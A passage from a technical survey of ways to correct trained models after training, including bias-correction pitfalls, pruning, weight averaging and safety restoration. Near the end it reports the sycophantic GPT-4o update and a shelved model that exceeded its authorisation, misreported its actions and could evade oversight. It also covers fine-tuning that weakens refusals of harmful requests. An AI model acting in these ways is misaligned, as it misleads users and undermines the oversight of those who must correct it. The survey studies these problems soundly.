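| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
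| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by the same amount in every row, so checking length alone would suggest that each correction had worked. The test set, original rewards and corrected rewards are also the same in every row, so the test scores are too. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help, because the correlations that determine the outcome exist only in the starting model's answers.

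The table uses negative values of ρ_c to match the experiment, in which shorter answers were more confident. The original proof uses positive values, so confidence falls along with length. Lamparth and colleagues still count this fall in confidence as substitution, because their definition includes any change in another bias, up or down. A correction that reduced two biases and improved quality would therefore count as a "contaminated success", although most developers would be pleased with it.

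The theorem shows that test scores can mislead, but not that they usually do. It also requires the test answers to differ from those of the starting model. If the test answers do come from the starting model and β is known, weighting each answer by exp(r/β) gives an estimate of the result of training, but the estimate becomes unreliable if training changes the model a lot.

### What to measure instead

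Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward model in a short training run, or by using it to choose the best of several answers, before claiming that the correction works. Developers should do this with at least two starting models from different families. They should report changes in answer quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as reward sizes before and after the correction.

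A second theorem shows that these measurements can distinguish the four outcomes, which is almost true by definition because the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and in the other biases. The practical difficulty is deciding which biases to measure, since even a perfect result would rule out substitution only among those measured.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies, and none reports enough to rule out substitution. Twelve show that answers improved, either from the trained model or when chosen with the corrected rewards, but do not track a stated list of other biases. In the best-of-64 tests, calibration by local regression reduced the Allen Institute model's accuracy on mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%, although the same method looked successful on AlpacaEval when measured across all prompts.

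Length and sycophancy may also be linked. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

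The argument applies to any numerical reward that a model trains against, including scores from written rubrics or automatic checks. Lamparth and colleagues extend it to DPO. The argument matters less if the reward model only ranks a fixed set of answers, because a test on similar answers directly measures how well it does that.

The theorem does not apply to a refitted image classifier either, because no second model learns to exploit its output. But Lamparth and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2023), who found that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one spurious cue can increase its reliance on others.

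## Selecting and removing components inside a network

Methods that work on internal components can recover a feature that an earlier layer computed and later layers discarded, or separate two parts of the network whose outputs the model later adds together. Refitting the final layer can do neither, because it only changes how the model weights the features that reach that layer. Component methods can also remove the part that produces an unwanted behaviour, if someone can find it and it does little else.

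### Choosing features from every layer

To recover features that later layers have discarded, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, extend DFR to the features of all layers. After standard training, their method, H2T-DFR, joins the features of every layer into one long list h_all and fits a linear head to that list on group-balanced data, with a group-lasso penalty:

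minimise over W and b: Σᵢ ℓ(W·h_all(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖

Here Wⱼ contains the weights from feature j to every class, and ‖Wⱼ‖ is its length. An L1 penalty can remove a feature for one class and keep it for another, whereas the group lasso tends to keep or drop the whole feature. A feature with weights of 0.3 and −0.4 has a length of 0.5, and one with weights of 0.05 and 0 has a length of 0.05. H2T-DFR ranks the features by this length, keeps the top few per cent, and fits a new head to them on balanced held-out data. (The paper's diagram shows the selection step using training data, but its text says validation data.)

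| Dataset | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: H2T-DFR |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |

The gain on CelebA is clear within this experiment, but it only brings accuracy to about the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for ordinary DFR. The gain on skin lesions is smaller than the variation between runs, and accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about two points. Hameed and colleagues note that ImageNet pretraining already provides robust features for Waterbirds, so the earlier layers probably had little to add.

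Most of the selected features came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features with unbalanced data, more came from early layers, perhaps because there are strong spurious features there. The results are consistent with some core features fading before the last layer, but a head with access to more features could also improve for other reasons.

### Reweighting the parts of a language model

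Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Each of these components adds its output to a running total, and the model multiplies the final total by a matrix U to get a logit for every possible next word. The logits are therefore also a sum:

logits = Σⱼ U·Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the output of component j after the model's final rescaling. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, used this to work out what each component would predict alone.

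In classification by prompting, a model reads a few labelled examples and then names the label of a new case. With three or four examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B averaged 61.2% accuracy over eight tasks. Its best single component for each task averaged 66.6%, although choosing that component required the test labels. The worst component for each task averaged 24.5%, below the 41.7% expected from guessing. In each of the four models tested, between 23% and 30% of components gave the same label to every case.

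Component reweighting gives each component its own weight:

logits = Σⱼ wⱼ(U·Cⱼ)

All the weights start at 1, and the method adjusts them to minimise the usual loss on labelled examples plus an L1 penalty, λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|. Of 24 labelled examples, three or four go into the prompt and the rest train the weights. The language model processes each example only once. The fit then uses only the stored contributions and takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

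Suppose a model with three components classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how much each component adds to the difference between the two logits (positive minus negative), so the model predicts "positive" when the total is above zero.

| Component | Positive review | Negative review | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Head that always favours "positive" | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
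| Head that is usually wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Total with every weight at 1 | +2 | +1 | |
| Total with the new weights | +2.5 | −2.5 | |

The original model classifies both reviews as positive. The reweighted model classifies both correctly, but so would subtracting 1.5 from each of the original totals, which leaves +0.5 and −0.5. Much of the benefit can therefore come from correcting the output without looking inside the model. Chang and colleagues tested this with a calibration method that learns one weight per label from the same examples.

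| Model | 24 examples in the prompt | Calibration | Component reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 63.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.5% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 72.7% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.9% | 79.0% | 79.5% |

Reweighting beat calibration by 0.5 to 2.1 points. These differences are statistically significant but much smaller than some of the gains over prompting. The five-point gain on Mistral is partly due to a weak baseline, because the model did better with three or four examples in the prompt (75.0%) than with 24.

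Like last-layer retraining, component reweighting fits a linear function to the outputs of a frozen network, but an ordinary final layer receives only the sum of the components' outputs. If the outputs of the reliable head and the usually wrong head lie along the same direction, no new final layer can separate their contributions, whereas component reweighting can. However, a single weight per component can't keep one part of a head's output and remove another.

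The method has not been shown to work for open-ended generation. In all their tests, Chang and colleagues had the model choose between a few one-word labels, and they applied the weights only at the last word of the prompt. Generating text would require applying the weights at every word, which they leave to future work.

### Resetting the weights that carry a bias

A bias may be spread over many weights that also do useful work. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, address this by changing some weights more than others. They use a small labelled dataset with balanced groups to estimate two quantities for each weight: its importance for correct predictions, P, and its importance for the difference in the model's predictions between groups, B. Each is an average squared gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss or the group difference is to that weight. After rescaling both to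 between 0 and 1 within each layer, they compute a soft mask:

Mᵢ = tanh(Bᵢ/Pᵢ)

A weight with B = 0.8 and P = 0.4 gets a mask value of 0.96, and one with B = 0.1 and P = 0.5 gets 0.20. SWiFT first fine-tunes the encoder with the head frozen, multiplying each weight's gradient by its mask value, so the first weight changes at nearly the normal rate and the second at a fifth of it. This step mainly reduces the group difference. SWiFT then sets the head weights with above-average mask values to zero and fine-tunes the whole head with the encoder frozen, mainly to improve accuracy. The fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many epochs as the original training.

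One test examined whether a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma could classify images from two new collections equally well on light and dark skin. The equalised-odds gap measures how much true and false positive rates differ between the two groups, so a smaller gap is better.

| Model | Fitzpatrick-17k: AUC | Fitzpatrick-17k: gap | DDI: AUC | DDI: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.601 | 0.113 |
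| Last layer fine-tuned for fairness | 0.571 | 0.113 | 0.590 | 0.088 |
| SWiFT | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.625 | 0.064 |

SWiFT improved both measures on both collections, though the corrected model is still a poor melanoma detector. Yan and colleagues chose the number of fine-tuning epochs after looking at results on Fitzpatrick-17k, so the smaller gain in AUC on DDI may better indicate how the method would perform on new data.

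Both steps were necessary. On Fitzpatrick-17k, AUC was 0.605 without the head step and 0.586 without the encoder step, the same as for the original model. A random mask gave 0.615, so the importance scores helped. The mask may have mattered less in separate experiments on chest X-rays, which used the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels a constant multiplier. The melanoma experiments used stochastic gradient descent, where the multiplier changes the step.

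### Suppressing a concept only when necessary

P-ClArC, the projection method from the earlier example of hurdles and zebras, needs no fine-tuning. It sets the activation along the unwanted concept's direction to its average for clean images. This can do harm if clean images also vary along that direction, and Bareeva and colleagues found that they do. In a ResNet-18 trained on the skin-lesion dataset ISIC2019, the direction for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may be relevant to diagnosis.

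The estimated direction may be inaccurate as well. Bareeva and colleagues pasted reflections onto clean images and compared the resulting change in activations with several estimates of the direction. The best estimate had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with that change, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates taken from the weights of a linear classifier that detects reflections reached at most 0.34.

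Bareeva and colleagues tested the reactive version, R-ClArC, on plasters, pen marks and reflections. Suppression depended on the predicted class, a test for the artifact, or both. The table shows accuracy on clean images and on images with a pasted reflection.

| Network and images | No correction | Always suppress | Class condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
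| ResNet-18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 63.0% |

Suppressing the artifacts everywhere reduced accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. For EfficientNet-B0, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0 to 8.5. Such a low score suggests the network was giving nearly every image the most common diagnosis.

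Requiring both conditions preserved accuracy on clean images but sometimes left the fault largely uncorrected. On VGG16, it raised accuracy on images with reflections by only seven points, compared with 37 for constant suppression. Using the class condition alone corrected more of the errors on all three networks, but it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images by nearly seven points. Bareeva and colleagues note that the conditions can fail to trigger when they should, and that suppression can still remove useful information from images that contain the artifact.

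### Pruning neurons and attention heads

Pruning removes a component by setting its output to zero. Developers often use it to make models smaller, but it can also correct behaviour. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice about people whose names suggested they were Black or white. In one scenario, the model's price estimate for a purchase varied with the name.

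To find the neurons responsible for the difference in advice, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its outgoing weights and summed the result over the prompt. They ranked the neurons separately for Black-associated and white-associated names, then pruned those that ranked near the top only for Black-associated names. If the top neurons were 12, 40 and 77 for Black-associated names and 12, 77, 3 and 58 for white-associated names, they would prune only neuron 40. This protects neurons that the task needs regardless of the name. But a high score shows only that a neuron is active, so some of the pruned neurons may recognise names without causing the difference in advice.

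Pruning reduced the average bias almost to zero when the test prompts came from the same context as the prompts used to choose the neurons. But pruning neurons chosen using financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in context-specific ways. They also found that pruning neurons generally worked better than pruning whole attention heads, and that it did not significantly increase anomalous answers.

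The choice of heads is difficult because their effects depend on one another. Two heads may do the same job, so that removing either has little effect but removing both does serious damage. An earlier method scored each head by removing it alone. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, instead search for a good combination. A model with 1,000 heads has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, and testing one takes several minutes. They therefore test a sample and train small neural networks to predict the results for the rest. The search turns one head on or off at a time, looking for a low value of

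ε·bias + (1 − ε)·perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, and ε sets the balance between the two aims. The search sometimes accepts a worse combination so that it doesn't get stuck.

On six language models, the method reduced gender bias by up to 40%. In four of the six, it found combinations that were better than the earlier method's on both bias and perplexity. Removing heads to reduce gender bias also reduced other biases, such as race and age bias, by up to 65%. These results seem more encouraging than those of Ma and colleagues, but the figures are best cases and the measure is different.

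Dasu and colleagues measure bias by scoring how toxic the model's text is for each group and adding up the absolute differences from the average. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three groups give a bias of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If all three scores were 0.3, the bias would be zero even though the text would be more toxic overall, so lower bias by this measure doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Their study covers more models, but the study by Ma and colleagues is more useful for judging whether a correction will hold in a new setting.

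### Removing whole experts

Mixture-of-experts language models have groups of feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word to a few of them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to move hazardous knowledge into particular experts and then deletes those experts. Some of the knowledge remains in other experts, in the attention layers and in parts that all words share, so the method adds a second stage of fine-tuning. This stage disrupts the model's internal states for hazardous text while keeping those for general text largely unchanged.

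Deleting an expert also changes how much the remaining ones contribute, as *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) explains. Suppose the router gives two chosen experts probabilities of 0.3 each and the next-best expert 0.1. Some models rescale the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1, giving 0.5 each, while others use the raw probabilities. If one chosen expert is deleted and the next-best replaces it, rescaling gives the survivor a weight of 0.75 and the replacement 0.25. The raw probabilities would total only 0.4, whereas a model trained with rescaling always had a total of 1. The paper predicts that perplexity will rise most when the rule used after deletion differs from the one used in training.

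### What can be stored in the weights

Pruning can be made permanent by setting a neuron's or attention head's outgoing weights to zero, which removes its contribution on every query. A developer can also delete an expert and its entry in the router. SWiFT produces an ordinary set of new weights. H2T-DFR stores a new output head, which also needs connections from the earlier layers. None of these corrections requires a second pass through the network.

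A linear layer's weights can also incorporate the suppression of a concept on every input, but reactive suppression has to run at each query.

Component reweighting falls between the two. The weights wⱼ are fixed after fitting, but they have to be applied to the separate contributions each time the model classifies an input. Reweighting changes only a head's direct contribution to the logits, whereas multiplying the head's stored output weights by wⱼ would also change the input to later layers. Applying the weights adds negligible computation compared with running the language model.

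### Damage to other abilities

The usual ways of identifying components give limited information about what happens when one is removed. Gradient-based scores describe the effect of a small change to a component, but removing it is a large change. Activation-based scores show when a component is active, but not everything it does. Removing the component and measuring the result is more reliable, but only for the abilities tested.

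Yan and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence of damage in image classifiers. They compared SWiFT with two pruning methods, FairPrune and DiffPrune, in 16 combinations of network, test collection and sensitive attribute. Their tables give these totals, with every change measured against the original model:

| Method | AUC fell | Average change in AUC | Equalised-odds gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
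| FairPrune | 16 of 16 | −0.045 | 9 of 16 |
| DiffPrune | 13 of 16 | −0.010 | 15 of 16 |
| SWiFT | 1 of 16 | +0.013 | 15 of 16 |

Pruning usually reduced the models' ability to detect disease, although DiffPrune's losses were often within the variation between runs. FairPrune's largest loss, from 0.880 to 0.715, occurred on chest X-rays, where the gap between groups also widened. The totals are not an independent estimate of how often pruning fails, because the 16 combinations share some models and data, and Yan and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. The totals do suggest that brief fine-tuning can avoid much of the damage.

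There is less evidence for language models. Dasu and colleagues check that a pruned model still works by measuring its perplexity, which is an average over ordinary text. If that text rarely requires a specialised skill, such as arithmetic, a model could lose the skill with little change in perplexity. Detecting such a loss requires testing the skill directly before and after pruning.

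## Choosing and averaging saved checkpoints

A training run usually produces a series of checkpoints, and fine-tuning the same base several times produces several finished models. Developers typically keep the last checkpoint or the one with the best validation score, and either can be the wrong choice. In the Waterbirds experiments described earlier, stopping early or late gave similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. A checkpoint that scores badly alone can also be part of the best combination. Combining the weights of existing checkpoints takes little computation and produces a single model that needs no more computation to run than one checkpoint.

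### Averaging and interpolating weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes the mean of K checkpoints from the same training run:

θ̄ = (1/K) Σₖ θₖ

A model soup applies the same formula to models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained base, for instance with different learning rates. Wortsman and colleagues introduced soups in 2022 and report that the method improves accuracy without slowing the model down.

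Interpolation mixes a pretrained model θ₀ with a fine-tuned version θ₁:

θ = (1−α)θ₀ + αθ₁ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Setting α to 0 gives the pretrained model, setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and values in between apply part of the fine-tuning. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is called a task vector, which developers also use to add or merge safety weights.

The simplest case is a mixture of two heads on the same frozen encoder. In the earlier example, the old head had a weight of 1 on the bird feature and 3 on the background feature, and the refitted head had weights of 3 and 0.2. An equal mixture of the two has weights of 2 and 1.6.

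| Image | Old head (α = 0) | Halfway (α = 0.5) | New head (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Waterbird on land | −2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Waterbird on water, mostly hidden | 2.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

Each original head gets one image wrong, but mixing them with any α between about 0.42 and 0.87 gets all three right. With linear heads, interpolating the weights is the same as interpolating the logits, so the mixture's outputs are predictable from those of the two heads. In a whole network, the weights of one layer act on the outputs of another, so averaging the weights no longer averages the logits.

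### When averaging works

Averaging works when the models lie in one region of low loss. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and a loss of (θ − 1)². Models at 0.8 and 1.3 have losses of 0.04 and 0.09, and their average, 1.05, has a loss of 0.0025. If the loss is (θ² − 1)² instead, models at −1 and 1 both have zero loss, but their average, 0, has a loss of 1.

The usual test is the loss barrier, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define as

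max over α of L(θ(α)) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

where L is the loss and θ(α) runs along the straight line between two models θ₁ and θ₂. The barrier is 0 in the one-region example and 1 in the other. They also give a bound on the harm from averaging two models:

L(θ_avg) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) ≤ (C/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where C is the greatest curvature of the loss. Halving the distance between the models reduces the possible harm to a quarter. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay close together, so the bound is tighter for them than for models trained independently.

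Averaging independently trained networks has a further problem, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose one network has a unit for the bird, c, and a unit for the background, s, with head weights of 3 and 0.2. Another network has the same units and head weights in the opposite order, so both compute 3c + 0.2s. If the units are linear, each unit in the averaged network outputs (c + s)/2 and each head weight is 1.6, so the logit is 1.6c + 1.6s. A waterbird on land, with c = 1 and s = −1, gets a logit of 2.8 from both original networks and 0 from their average.

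One remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Song and Zheng note that the averaged network's activations may still have the wrong scale and need another correction. Fine-tuning from a shared base mostly avoids the mismatch between units, because each unit tends to keep the role it acquired in pretraining.

Averaging can fail even when the models share a base. Song and Zheng cite Lubana and colleagues (2023), who found that models relying on fundamentally different features cannot be connected by simple low-loss paths. This matters for spurious correlations because a developer may want to mix a model that uses the background with one that uses the bird. The developer could measure the loss at several values of α to check for a barrier, and accuracy by group to see whether the mixture is any better.

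### Post-hoc reversal

Choosing the best checkpoints and then averaging them assumes that better models make better averages. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, show that this is often false. They tested SWA and two other operations on trained models:

- **Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by a number τ, chosen to minimise the loss on validation data. It changes how confident the model is but never which class it predicts. One can store the change by dividing the head's weights and constants by τ.
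- **Ensembling** runs several models on each input and averages their temperature-scaled logits. Unlike the other two, it multiplies the cost of every query.

Post-hoc reversal occurs when one set of checkpoints is worse than another before such an operation and better after it. Ranjan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the stopping point by the score of the finished combination. If M is the error or loss on validation data, the ordinary rule and their rule for SWA are

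ordinary: T = argmin over T of M(θ_T)
post-hoc: T = argmin over T of M((θ₁ + … + θ_T)/T)

with temperature scaling applied before M is measured in the post-hoc rule. The average includes every checkpoint from the first epoch to epoch T, so it is enough to keep a running mean. For an ensemble of several runs, they use the same T for every run, because searching all the combinations would be expensive.

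The main tests use CIFAR-10-N, which has the same images as CIFAR-10 but several sets of labels from human annotators. In the noisiest set, an image gets a wrong label whenever any of its three annotators gave one, so about 40% of the labels are wrong. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, which are sometimes impossible to tell apart from the image alone. The table gives test error for a single checkpoint without temperature scaling, and for SWA and an ensemble of eight SWA models with temperature scaling.

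| Data | Single checkpoint | SWA, ordinary rule | SWA, post-hoc rule | SWA ensemble, ordinary rule | SWA ensemble, post-hoc rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-N, clean labels | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% | 8.30% | 8.24% |
| CIFAR-10-N, 17% wrong | 28.63% | 27.13% | 24.84% | 24.80% | 23.50% |
| CIFAR-10-N, 40% wrong | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% | 44.30% | 42.88% |
| FMoW | 43.20% | 42.69% | 39.92% | 37.95% | 34.93% |

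With clean labels, the choice of stopping rule makes no real difference. With 40% of the labels wrong, the ordinary rule stops after about 10 epochs, while the post-hoc rule for the ensemble stops after 24. The individual checkpoints at epoch 24 have a higher average error (49.67% compared with 46.84%), but the ensemble built from the longer runs has a lower error (42.88% compared with 44.30%).

These gains look small partly because the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. A classifier that gave every image its true class would still have a measured error of about 40%. The post-hoc rule reduces the ensemble's error above that level from about 4.1 percentage points to 2.7.

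Ranjan and colleagues also found reversals between model sizes and between learning-rate schedules. On FMoW, a constant learning rate produced the worst individual models but the best combinations. When they fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on chat conversations, the two-epoch checkpoint predicted text less well than the one-epoch checkpoint, but the order reversed after averaging and temperature scaling.

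### Why worse checkpoints can make better averages

The proposed explanation is that a network trained on noisy labels keeps learning useful patterns from the correctly labelled examples while it memorises the wrong labels. Memorisation harms a single late checkpoint, but averaging removes much of it because the influence of wrong labels is unstable. On the noisiest CIFAR-10-N labels, the predicted class changed between consecutive epochs about twice as often for mislabelled training examples as for correctly labelled ones. During the epochs when reversal occurred, SWA lowered the training error on the correctly labelled examples and raised it on the mislabelled ones, as the explanation predicts.

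Temperature scaling corrects a different fault, the growth of the logits late in training described in the section on loss weighting. This growth increases the loss from a network's mistakes on new data, even if the network makes no more of them. When loss on FMoW was the measure, the ordinary rule stopped after 2 epochs and the post-hoc rule after 50. Between those points, the individual models' loss rose from 1.58 to 2.83, while the scaled ensemble's loss fell from 1.49 to 1.31.

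Post-hoc selection helps little when a model keeps improving throughout training, which is common if the labels are clean, the data are plentiful or the training is strongly regularised. It can also do slightly worse than the ordinary rule. On one dataset of online discussions, the ensemble's error was 51.26% with post-hoc selection and 50.34% with the ordinary rule. The method also needs later checkpoints, so a developer who stopped the run at the best single score would have to resume training to get them.

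A more serious concern for spurious correlations is that averaging might weaken the influence of rare groups, since a waterbird on land contradicts the usual pattern in much the same way as a mislabelled image. Ranjan and colleagues measure overall error and loss, which would not reveal this effect. Where a rare group matters, M in the selection rule should be the error on the worst group.

### Random changes near the pretrained weights

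The models worth choosing from need not come from a training run at all. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made random changes to the weights of pretrained language models and found that many of the changed models were better at a given task. Their procedure, RandOpt, has three steps:

1. Create N candidates by adding random noise to every weight, θᵢ = θ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and σᵢ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
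2. Score each candidate on about 200 training examples and keep the best K.
3. Run all K on each new question and take the most common answer.

The main experiments used N = 5,000 and K = 50. Storing the result takes hardly any space beyond the original model, because a random seed and a value of σ are enough to recreate each candidate.

Random changes to a model's weights are more likely to produce a good model when the original is larger. Virtually none of the changes to the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights matched or improved its accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 64% for the version with 32 billion. However, most of the improved models were specialists, and a change that helped with one task tended to harm others.

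Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use gradients, on six models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 families. These are the results for OLMo 3 7B Instruct:

| Task | Original | Original, majority vote | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number) | 64.8% | 66.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
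| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.6% | 61.5% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 73.7% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 65.9% | 60.5% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Putting a story in order | 64.0% | 63.2% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 27.2% | 30.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 43.0% |

RandOpt does best on three of the five tasks, but it combines 50 answers to each question by voting, while PPO and GRPO give one. On Countdown, voting over 50 answers also raised the accuracy of the models trained with PPO and GRPO to about 79%, which removed more than half of RandOpt's lead. Voting alone does not explain RandOpt's gains. With a single candidate (K = 1), it still improved on the original model but was much less effective.

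Some of the improvement is also superficial. In an analysis of Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, 19.0 points of the gain came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

Gan and Isola describe the training computation as equal for all methods. RandOpt only has to run the model, which by their formulas takes a quarter as much computation per answer as GRPO and a seventh as much as PPO, so it can try many more answers with the same computation. Their published settings suggest that the totals are not closely matched, since PPO uses only about half as much computation as RandOpt. RandOpt has a clearer advantage in speed because it can test every candidate at the same time. On a cluster of 200 GH200 processors, a smaller search with 2,000 candidates took 3.2 minutes. That search reached 70% on Countdown, far below the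 85% from the full search and only about five points above the original model.

To avoid running 50 models for every question, Gan and Isola fine-tuned a single model on the ensemble's answers, which added about 2% to the training computation. On GSM8K, the single 3-billion-weight model scored 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the ensemble and 79.8% for the original model. This fine-tuning uses gradients, so the version that takes the least computation to run is no longer produced by selection alone.

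RandOpt fails on networks without pretraining and is weak on small ones. Voting also requires short answers that can be counted, which rules out most ordinary conversation. Gan and Isola present RandOpt as a way to study pretrained models and do not claim that it is better than other training methods. Their results support the idea that useful corrections can lie close to a model's existing weights. The results also suggest a risk of side effects, because choosing a candidate by its score on one task will often select one that is worse at something else.

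### Returning GPT-4o to an earlier version

Companies that serve a model to the public can correct a bad update by restoring the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

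A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings favour the flattering answer by 1.5 points. With the main signal alone, training favours candour. If the ratings count with a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although the main signal has not changed. (OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.)

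OpenAI's tests before release did not measure sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results and later called this the wrong decision. The users' positive reaction was weak evidence, since user ratings were also part of the reward.

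The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and said this would quickly reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said in a shorter statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was still testing new fixes.

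Restoring the previous version had an advantage over patching the new one because OpenAI did not need to know which change was responsible. Days later, it still had only an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed. The previous version had also been in public use, so its behaviour was better known than that of a newly patched model. The rollback presumably also removed whatever the update had improved. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy for the prompt change or the restored version, so it is unclear how much better the rollback worked.

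### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected a new version that it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had not met the company's standards in internal tests. It tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Rai cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

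Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new version had still improved in some respects, including being less likely to avoid tasks, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* (2026). Choosing between whole versions means accepting or rejecting all the changes together. Interpolating between the two versions' weights might keep some of the improvement, but only if there is no loss barrier between them and the unwanted behaviour fades faster than the useful one. The press reports do not mention anyone trying this.

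For users, the decision is much like a rollback, because they stay with earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra, released a few weeks before. It also avoids the days of exposure that came before the GPT-4o rollback. The decision was possible because the tests covered the behaviour that went wrong. But keeping an earlier model does not make it safe. Rai notes OpenAI's warning that its models can sometimes evade human oversight.

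It is less clear whether the decision is permanent. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, calls it a cancellation, Rai calls it a shelving, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI gave no new date. A developer that withholds a release can still try to correct the model by continuing to train the rejected weights, or by returning to a checkpoint from before the problem appeared and changing the later training.

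## Restoring safety behaviour lost in fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning for a task can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. The training loss depends only on the task answers, so it doesn't penalise weight changes that weaken refusals. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, measured the effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat using 550 harmful questions. The original model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of them, compared with 31.1% after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 46.4% after fine-tuning on programming tasks.

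Those figures are for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a change ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, LoRA stores about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The stored weights, called an adapter, are small enough to share online, and people often share them without the training data. Someone who downloads an adapter may therefore be unable to repeat the training with safety examples added, and would then have to work with the stored weights.

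### Adding a safety vector

RESTA, the method that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose, applies the idea of a task vector to safety:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γ(θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

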